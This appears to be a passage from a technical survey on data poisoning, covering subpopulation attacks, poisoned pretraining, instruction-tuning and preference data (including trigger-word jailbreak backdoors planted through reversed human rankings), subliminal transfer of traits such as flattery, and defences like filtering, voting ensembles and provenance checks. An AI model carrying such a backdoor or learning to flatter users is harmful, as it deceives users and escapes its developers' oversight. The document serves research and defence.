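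A dataset with equal classes can still contain rare groups, such as green cars or elderly people, and class weights don't correct for their rarity. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack on such groups. It falls between a targeted and an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker wants the model to fail on a whole group, including members he has never seen, and to work normally elsewhere. He needs no trigger, and in the basic version he collects examples of the group from a separate dataset and adds them to the training data with a false label.

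The researchers set the number of poisons relative to the size of the group. On CIFAR-10, they clustered the images into 100 groups in a network's feature space and attacked one group at a time. With one poison for every clean member, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 62 percentage points of accuracy, while accuracy on the other images fell by 1.3 points. In the worst case, 126 poisons among 25,000 training images (ε of 0.5%) lowered a group's accuracy by 74 points. These groups are the most vulnerable of the 100, so the typical loss is smaller. The attack depends on knowing the victim's feature space. When the researchers formed the groups with a different network, the five worst losses averaged 16 points.

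Groups defined by human descriptions were harder to attack than clusters. On a dataset of faces, the five worst-hit combinations of race and age lost 19 points on average with two poisons per clean member, compared with 34 points for the five worst-hit clusters.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no purely algorithmic defence can protect a learner that decides each group separately by majority vote, because the attacker can always outvote a small group. Real networks only partly behave this way, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even when it contained twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

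A group's size alone does not reliably predict how vulnerable it is to poisoning. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked linear support vector machines trained on a census dataset, targeting thousands of groups. They found no strong correlation between a group's size and the number of poisons needed to make the model misclassify half of it. A better predictor was how much the loss on all the clean data rises under a model that misclassifies the group. If the boundary can move past a group without crossing many other examples, that loss rises little and the attack is easier. In one artificial dataset, two groups of similar size lay equally far from the boundary, yet one took twice as many poisons as the other.

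Before attacking, Rose and colleagues excluded the 1,602 of 4,338 groups that the clean model already got wrong at least half the time. *Poisoned Acoustics* needed the same check for trucks.

In deep networks, very small groups can be harder to poison than larger ones. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, flipped labels in groups defined by human annotations, such as non-toxic online comments that mention Buddhists. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell by an average of only 4 points for the comments and 9 points for celebrity photographs, even when a large share of each group's labels were flipped. The networks apparently memorised the few false labels without applying them to the rest of the group.

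Larger models were generally more vulnerable, especially on medium-sized groups. Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in a group of 314 comments. The smallest language model they tested lost 2 points of accuracy on that group, and a larger one lost 82. A poisoned dataset that seems harmless when tested on a small model may therefore seriously damage a larger one.

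## What counts as a false label when a model learns from text?

Each comment in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues had a separate label, toxic or non-toxic, which an attacker could flip. Most of the text that trains a chatbot has no such label. A chatbot's model learns in three stages and predicts something different in each.

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and the loss is −log p(next token | text so far). In instruction tuning, it learns from requests paired with responses, and the loss usually covers only the response. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same request that a person or another model has ranked. The table gives the nearest equivalents of dirty and clean labels for an attacker who wants a model to favour Sydney.

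| Stage | What serves as the label | Nearest to a dirty label | Nearest to a clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Accurate articles about Australia, nearly all of them about Sydney |
| Instruction tuning | The response | "Sydney", in response to a question about Australia's capital | "Sydney", every time a user asks for an Australian city to visit |
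| Preference training | The ranking | "Sydney" above "Canberra", for the question about the capital | The Sydney trip above an equally good Melbourne trip, every time |

Strictly speaking, even the dirty label in the first row is correct. If a web page contains that false sentence, "Sydney" is the next token on the page. In a quiz show transcript, the same sentence could be an accurate record of a contestant's wrong answer. Each example in the last column is acceptable on its own, and only the collection is slanted, like the genuine stop signs that were all photographed in fog.

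### False medical statements in pretraining

Alber and colleagues tested the pretraining equivalent of a false label in a *Nature Medicine* study (January 2025). According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, they inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training collection for language models. One example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

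The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data. The rise is modest, but it needed no trigger, so an ordinary user could come across the false advice. An even smaller share of misinformation may have an effect, because the study did not identify a lower bound, according to a news report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*.

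The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, probably because few test questions cover what the attacker changed, as with poisoned image classifiers. Good benchmark scores therefore can't show that a medical model is free of planted errors. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning. Versions of GPT-4o trained on poisoned medical answers scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks.

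### Both kinds of label in instruction tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of poison. They wanted a model to respond "positive" to any text that mentioned James Bond. Each poison example paired a text containing the name with that response. The texts were negative in the dirty-label poisons and positive in the clean-label ones. A developer who relabelled the clean-label poisons would give them the same labels, so the attack would still work.

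To choose the texts, the researchers started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If a text mentions the name x times and has a score s for "positive", a training example labelled "positive" pulls the name's weight up by

x / (1 + e^s).

The pull is only 0.05 for a clearly positive text (s = 3) that mentions the name once, 1.5 for a borderline text (s = 0) that mentions it three times, and 2.9 for a clearly negative text (s = −3) with three mentions and a false label. A clean-label attacker should therefore look for texts that repeat the name and that a model misclassifies as negative. Clean-label backdoors in images also need such hard examples.

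This search also turned up many texts whose original labels were wrong, which the researchers had to remove by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive. Some annotators might have called them neutral, so the distinction between the two kinds of poison was partly a matter of opinion.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and put poisoned examples in five of those datasets. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other tasks, such as detecting threats or judging product reviews. The table shows how often the models classified these texts as positive.

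| Poison count | ε (approximate) | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| 200 | 4% | – | 71.6% |
| 400 | 7% | – | 77.6% |

Even 400 correctly labelled poisons had less effect than 100 mislabelled ones. Model size also mattered, since the smallest model, with 770 million parameters, reached only 24.8% with correctly labelled poisons. The training sets were small by current standards, and the attacker supplied a noticeable share of the examples.

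The researchers also attacked tasks with open-ended answers, such as summarising and translating. In the poisoned examples, the response to any request that mentioned the name was just the name, which is plainly wrong. When the name appeared in new tasks, the models' scores fell by 39.3 points on average, and their answers often shrank to a character or two. The poisoned examples had to cover a variety of tasks. When all 756 came from two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the name was inserted. Spreading the 756 examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by more than 40 points.

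An open-ended request has many good responses, so an attacker can often choose a correct one that serves his purpose. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) focuses on such clean-label responses, which are hard to detect by reading.

### Reversed rankings

A ranking is closer to an ordinary label than a written response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score responses, then tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model's loss on one ranked pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the higher-ranked response's score minus the other's. This is the logistic loss from the start of the report, and reversing the ranking changes the sign of m, as flipping a label does.

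Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator whose job is to pick the less harmful of two responses. The annotator adds a secret trigger word to some requests and, for those requests, picks the more harmful response. The goal is a chatbot that complies with harmful requests whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves safely.

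The reward model was easy to poison. The table shows how often it scored the safer response higher.

| ε | 7 billion parameters, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot was much harder. It took about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, at both model sizes. 3% was enough if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic. It was also enough if the developers ran the final tuning stage twice as long, though the backdoor was then weaker. Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical. They also assumed that nobody checked the annotators' work and that the developers reused the annotators' requests in the final stage, where the attacker no longer chooses the responses.

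Many developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ranked pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *SAFER* (2025) cites work that planted a backdoor this way with 0.5% poisoned pairs. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the backdoor has to survive only one stage of training.

DPO's loss has the same form, with m now measuring how much training has shifted the chatbot towards the higher-ranked response. A correctly ranked pair pulls m up with strength 1/(1 + e^m), while the reversed pair pulls it down with strength 1/(1 + e^(−m)). These strengths add up to 1, so reversing a pair changes its gradient by the same multiple of ∇m, whatever the model currently prefers. If m is a linear function of the parameters, ∇m is constant, and anyone with the data can calculate this change for every pair before training starts. *Robust Direct Preference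 Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds on this property to limit the damage from reversed pairs.

An attacker who can reverse existing rankings may have an advantage over one who can only add new pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical finding that an attacker may need to add a large number of pairs to mislead the training.

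### Rankings that nobody reversed

Preference data can also change a model's behaviour when nobody has altered the rankings. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000, using a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The method favours pairs whose ranking agrees slightly with a chosen trait, such as flattering the user, though the selected pairs look unrelated to that trait.

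Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. This held for the small model that had guided the selection and for four unrelated models. Every pair in these training sets came from the selection, so an attacker would have to control which pairs enter the dataset. Someone who could only add a few pairs to a larger dataset would probably have much less effect.

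Some rankings can't be wrong. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of numbers and had it write several continuations of each. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, served as the judge. The researchers ranked the continuations by how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to them, then trained the first copy on the highest- and lowest-ranked continuation of each list.

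With cats, DPO on these rankings raised the model's preference for the animal by 5.5 points compared with a control model. Reversing every ranking lowered it by 7.9 points. The rankings must therefore have transmitted the preference, although each contains only one bit of information. The effect was weakest for pandas, and the main experiments required access to the judge's probabilities. No annotator could say which of two meaningless lists should rank higher, so these labels are neither true nor false, like the label "malignant" on cell measurements that no tissue could produce.

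### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The experiment with the judge is a variant of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the result as a 48-percentage-point increase in how often the student named the owl as its favourite animal. Number sequences from a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour passed on that behaviour too.

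The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect nearly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, an open model, on data from GPT-4o.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs change with its parameters. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step of size α on half the squared difference moves the student by αJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this step with Δ is

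Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting parameters also has a different J, so the guarantee fails. The calculation covers one small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. It does not prove that the student picks up the trait.

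In practice, the effect is inconsistent. Hu, Koyejo and Potts found almost no effect in two Llama models under the usual training recipe. That recipe uses LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. But when Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, the effect became stronger and appeared in the Llama models too, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

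Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one copy of a model to another. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. After checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When the animal was the dolphin, that copy chose it 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

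The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, so the wording passed on the preference even though the content contradicted it. For eagles, the rise was 12.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that paraphrases can pass on a preference, in this case for tigers in a Llama model.

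These experiments used the same model as teacher and student, which limits what an outside attacker could do with the method. That limit may not always hold, since Draganov and colleagues report poisoned instruction data that worked across model families and survived every data-level defence they tested. The attack's success depended on the poisoned data's share of the training set, whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on a fixed number of poisoned examples.

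### Could a reader object?

For text, it is often more useful to ask whether a careful reader who sees one training example and its task could object to the example than to ask whether its label is true. Such a reader would object to the random tokens that Souly and colleagues put in their documents, although gibberish states nothing false, but would have to accept a faithful paraphrase of an insult to dolphins. This part of the distinction between dirty and clean labels applies to all three stages of training.

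Whether a label is recognized as false depends on who reads it. An anaesthetist would reject a false claim about a dose, but most annotators would accept it. When the label is a ranking of two responses, even an expert's objection may be weak evidence that the label is false. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward models disagreed with the human ranking on about a quarter of ordinary pairs, and people often disagree with one another about such pairs too. A reader who finds one reversed ranking therefore can't tell whether it is sabotage or an honest difference of opinion.

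Reading each example more carefully won't help if no single example is objectionable. The paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher differ from a neutral teacher's only in how often certain wordings occur. That difference can be detected only by comparing many examples or by observing how the trained model behaves.

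## Can poisoned examples be found, or their effect limited?

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to delete the poisons before training, or train in a way that limits how much a few examples can change the model. Deleting poisons requires a property that distinguishes them from clean examples, such as a false label. Clean-label poisons are labeled correctly, so a filter that works well on dirty-label poisons may miss them completely.

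### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Suppose a training set has a million examples and 100 of them are poisons (ε = 0.01%). A filter catches 99% of the poisons and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. It flags 99 poisons and 9,999 clean examples, so only about one flagged example in 102 is a poison. Checking every flagged example by hand would take 168 hours at a minute each. If ε were 1%, half of the flagged examples would be poisons.

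Deleting everything the filter flags removes only 1% of the data, but filters tend to flag unusual examples, which a model needs to handle rare inputs. Checking by hand doesn't help much with clean-label poisons. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered inputs and unchanged labels.

Papers also use "false positives" for two different quantities. *SAGE* reports that 35–51% of the images its filter removed were clean. This section uses the term for the share of all clean images that a filter removes, which in those tests was 0.6–1.0%. The tests had 500 poisons among 50,000 images. If a set of that size had only five poisons and the filter removed the same share of clean images, it would remove roughly 270 to 510 clean images to find them.

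### Checking the labels

The simplest way to audit labels is to train a model on the suspect data and flag the examples with the highest loss, since a false label should be hard to fit. But a large network eventually fits false labels too. Dey and Islam tested a loss filter on FLIP, the label-only backdoor, with 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels flipped. Catching 90% of the false labels required deleting 30% of the clean images when the backdoor made the model classify trucks as deer, and 61% when it made the model classify dogs as cats.

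Another audit finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours in feature space and counts how many have a different label. Dey and Islam ran this test on the dog backdoor in three feature spaces and measured AUROC, the probability that a random poison looks more suspicious than a random clean image, which is 0.5 for guessing. The test scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the first, trained on the true labels. The test did poorly in the first case because training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats.

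Their best audit also uses DINOv2. It computes the average feature vector μ of each class and gives an example with features f and label y the score

max over classes c of (f · μ_c) − f · μ_y.

The score is high when an image resembles another class more than the one on its label. Because false labels distort the class averages, the audit drops the 20% of images in each class that are farthest from the average, then recomputes the averages.

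### Clusters and outliers

Some filters look within each class for a group of examples that the network represents differently from the rest, regardless of whether their labels fit. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the examples farthest out along it.

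Small groups of poisoned examples are hard to find this way. If they make up a share w of a class and lie a distance d from its clean examples, they add about w(1 − w)d² to the variance in that direction. To double a variance of 1, they must lie 3.3 standard deviations away if they make up 10% of the class, but 10 standard deviations away if they make up 1%. SPECTRE, a later method, first estimates the spread of the clean examples in a way that resists outliers, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation no longer hides the poisoned examples.

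The table shows what share of the clean images each filter deleted in Dey and Islam's tests to catch 90% of the false labels.

| Filter | Features from | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poisoned model | 30% | 61% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned model | 23% | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned model | 18% | 49% |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned model | 18% | Never caught 90% |
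| Class averages | DINOv2 | 0.1% | 4.3% |

DINOv2 does not improve every filter. Among images labelled "cat", activation clustering scored 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The separate cluster forms as the poisoned model learns the backdoor, so it does not appear in the features of a network that never saw the false labels.

Dey and Islam then retrained the model on the images each filter kept. For the truck backdoor, the class-average audit deleted 2,981 images and cut attack success from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE cut it to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images. The dog backdoor was harder to remove. It still worked 24% of the time after the class-average audit and 51% of the time after SPECTRE. A model trained on true labels makes the same mistake 6% of the time.

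A good detection score did not always lead to a safer model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC on the dog backdoor than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the audit. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all the images, whereas the developer deletes only those at the top of the ranking.

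These results come from one dataset, one network design and one trigger. DINOv2 was also trained on web pictures that resemble those in CIFAR-10, so the audit might do much worse on medical scans.

### Clean-label poisons and their neighbours

Checking labels against content should reveal little wrong with a clean-label poison. A feature collision does place an image among neighbours with a different label, but only in a feature space similar to the one the attacker used.

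Deep k-NN removes every example whose label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, it removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 convex-polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. In both cases, the features came from a network trained on clean data.

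The number of neighbours, k, should be more than twice the poison count, so that clean images of the target's class can outvote the poisons. Since the developer doesn't know that count, the paper recommends setting k to between one and two times the size of a class. The target's class must also be large enough to win the vote. The defence became less reliable when that class had under 70% as many images as the others, though copying its images until the classes were equal solved the problem. (As the section on imbalance showed, other detectors also fail on rare classes.)

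These poisons were easy to catch. The feature-collision images contained a faint copy of the target, and each convex-polytope attack used only five poisons. When *SAGE* tested Deep k-NN against 500 poisons with a strict limit on pixel changes, the defense found between 4% and 44% of them, depending on the attack and the limit. The limit probably kept many poisons close to their own class. Gradient matching, the hardest attack to detect, doesn't need poisons to be near the target.

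### Comparison with a few verified examples

SAGE, the filter that the paper proposes, starts from 22 images that an expert has checked. Twenty are clean, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two are confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a feature vector. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is a poison as

Σ e^(τ·sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ e^(τ·sᵢⱼ),

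where both sums run over the verified images j. Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors, gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. It fits no parameters to the 22 images, which are too few to train a classifier on.

The table compares SAGE with three other filters on clean-label attacks with 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255. EPIC drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images removed.

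| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99% / 0.6% | 99% / 0.7% | 96% / 0.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 17% / 0.4% | 35% / 0.4% | 8% / 0.4% |
| Meta-Sift | 8% / 1.9% | 17% / 1.8% | 10% / 1.9% |
| EPIC | 91% / 18% | 96% / 18% | 12% / 41% |

EPIC did worse against gradient matching than deleting images at random, because it removed a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones.

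After SAGE's filtering, the three attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. The filtering may not fully explain the low success rate of gradient matching, though. At the strictest pixel limit, the Deep k-NN filter removed about 205 images and left 481 of the 500 poisons in place, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 205 of 50,000 images can't plausibly lower accuracy by five points, so the defended models were probably trained differently in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack.

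SAGE did less well on clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rates of four attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering cut the rate for one of the four to 4% but left the other three at 89% or more. FLARE, which looks for clusters across all the layers of a network, held every attack to about 10% or less, but it deleted so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

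The two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part to obtain. An expert who recognises every poison but inspects images at random must check about 200 to find two at ε = 1%, and about 20,000 at ε = 0.01%. A developer investigating a known attack may already have some. Mistakes in the verified set could also seriously weaken the filter. *SAGE* cites tests in which five other defences that rely on verified clean data all failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. It did not test how such mistakes affect its own filter.

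A developer can also combine several signals to find poisoned examples. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) scored safety messages between vehicles by distance from each class, neighbours' labels, loss and whether they were near-duplicates. They relabelled the most suspicious messages and deleted some of the others. This kept attack success low, but they don't report detection or false-positive rates.

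Filters can fail against an attacker who knows how they work, so detection rates measured on unprepared attackers are probably too optimistic.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited the effect of poisoned examples without having to find them. Their method splits the training set into many parts, assigning each example by a fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values. It trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Because the rule depends only on the example itself, an inserted example affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

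Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 90 for "stop" over "speed limit". At worst, each inserted example switches one vote, which narrows the lead by two. After 35 switches, the vote is tied at 125 each. The answer is therefore safe against 35 insertions if ties go to "stop", and against 34 if they go to "speed limit". In general, the number of insertions the vote tolerates is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

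where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A deletion also counts as one change and an alteration as two, so 35 insertions correspond to only 17 alterations.

The proof assumes that a single poison can make the model trained on it give any answer, so it covers both false and correct labels. The guarantee also holds when the data are already poisoned, because the vote would have been the same on any dataset within the guaranteed distance, including the unknown clean one. But it guarantees only that the answer would not change, and that answer may be wrong.

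The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The certified count is the largest number of changes to the training set for which at least half of all test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay that way.

| Dataset | Attacker may | Parts | Certified count | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Road signs | Insert or delete | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
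| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

With k parts, the certified count can't exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model with less data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time by itself, while ordinary training on the whole dataset gives well over 90% accuracy.

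The guarantee against label flips is much stronger because it assumes that the images are genuine. The developer can then learn features from all 50,000 images without using labels, and needs each part's labels only to train a simple classifier. Clean-label attackers usually alter images, so only the weaker guarantee holds against them.

### Could fewer parts be enough?

Assuming that one flipped label can change a model's answer is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand and uses this to calculate how many the vote can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the vote then tolerated a median of 219 flips with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. The ten-part result is below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of classifier. The calculation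 is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and these results depended on a strong penalty on large weights.

Voting also works for text, with each model voting on the next token or phrase. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote pick a different valid tool. Accuracy was 67%, up from 40% without fine-tuning, so the models often agreed on the wrong tool. Running all 500 on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

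The guarantees for preference training were weaker. With 20 parts and nine changed examples, the basic vote guaranteed the first token of the response on only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model.

### Certified counts against real attacks

On CIFAR-10, a certified count of nine insertions or deletions covers only four altered images. Gradient matching altered 500, and even the simple dirty-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues used 75. The guarantee against label flips is closer to the number that attacks use. FLIP's wave pattern worked 55% of the time with 300 flips and 87% with 500, and Levine and Feizi's vote tolerates 392. But they measured that count on images without a trigger, and the vote may have a narrower margin on images with one.

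The tool-choosing models can tolerate more poisoned examples than some fine-tuning attacks have used. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the tasks differ, and Ghitu and Wicker say that backdoors with triggers remain an open problem. Their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it wouldn't help if the original model was already poisoned.

Voting among models can help even when the attacker poisons more examples than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make models insert a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

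### The lethal dose conjecture

A better defence might tolerate more poisons than voting does. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for any defence. Suppose the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. The conjecture states that no defence using a training set of N examples can then tolerate more than N/n poisons, give or take a constant factor. For example, if recognising a certain frog takes 1,000 images, the limit for a training set of 50,000 is on the order of 50 poisons. With 50 poisons in the set, a random sample of 1,000 images contains one on average.

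The argument behind it compares two possible worlds in which the input has different correct labels but the data differ only in a share δ of the examples. The chance that a sample of n examples shows which world is real is at most about nδ, so a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples. An attacker who changes a share δ of the training set can make one world's data look exactly like the other's. This suggests the inverse relationship between n and the tolerable share of poisons, but doesn't prove it in general, because a learner may need many more than 1/δ examples.

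Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner must memorise the labels of m unrelated, equally common inputs. It needs on the order of m examples to learn any one label, and a training set of N examples can tolerate about N/m poisons, which is also the average number of copies of each input in the set. This agrees with the density rule, in which the attacker has to outnumber the clean examples in one place. In another task, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points.

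If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence. A developer can split N examples into N/n parts, with n large enough that most of the models trained on them classify the input correctly. The vote then tolerates a number of poisons proportional to N/n. Improving the guarantee requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation to train on smaller parts without losing accuracy, which roughly doubled the certified counts on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on road signs.

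The conjecture is about a single chosen input and an attacker who can both insert and delete examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attackers who can only insert examples.

### Checking where the data came from

Provenance checks use an example's history instead of its content, so they work equally well whether its label is false or correct. A dataset's publisher can sign a list of cryptographic hashes, one for each file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so anyone who downloads the data can detect files that have changed since the list was made. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired web domain and puts new images at the old addresses. But it would also reject genuine images that a website has resized.

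A signature can't show that the data were clean when the publisher signed them. If an attacker posts a poisoned image before the publisher collects it, or a dishonest annotator supplies a false label, the signed list will include the poison as a valid entry. The publisher needs to sign the labels as well as the images, because FLIP changes only the labels. A signature also doesn't protect against malicious augmentation code, which alters the examples after the developer has checked them.

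Records of who supplied each example help even when data was poisoned before collection. A developer can use them to cap how many examples come from any one source, which limits the number of poisoned examples unless the attacker controls several sources. If one poisoned example is found, the developer can also remove everything else from the same source and retrain.
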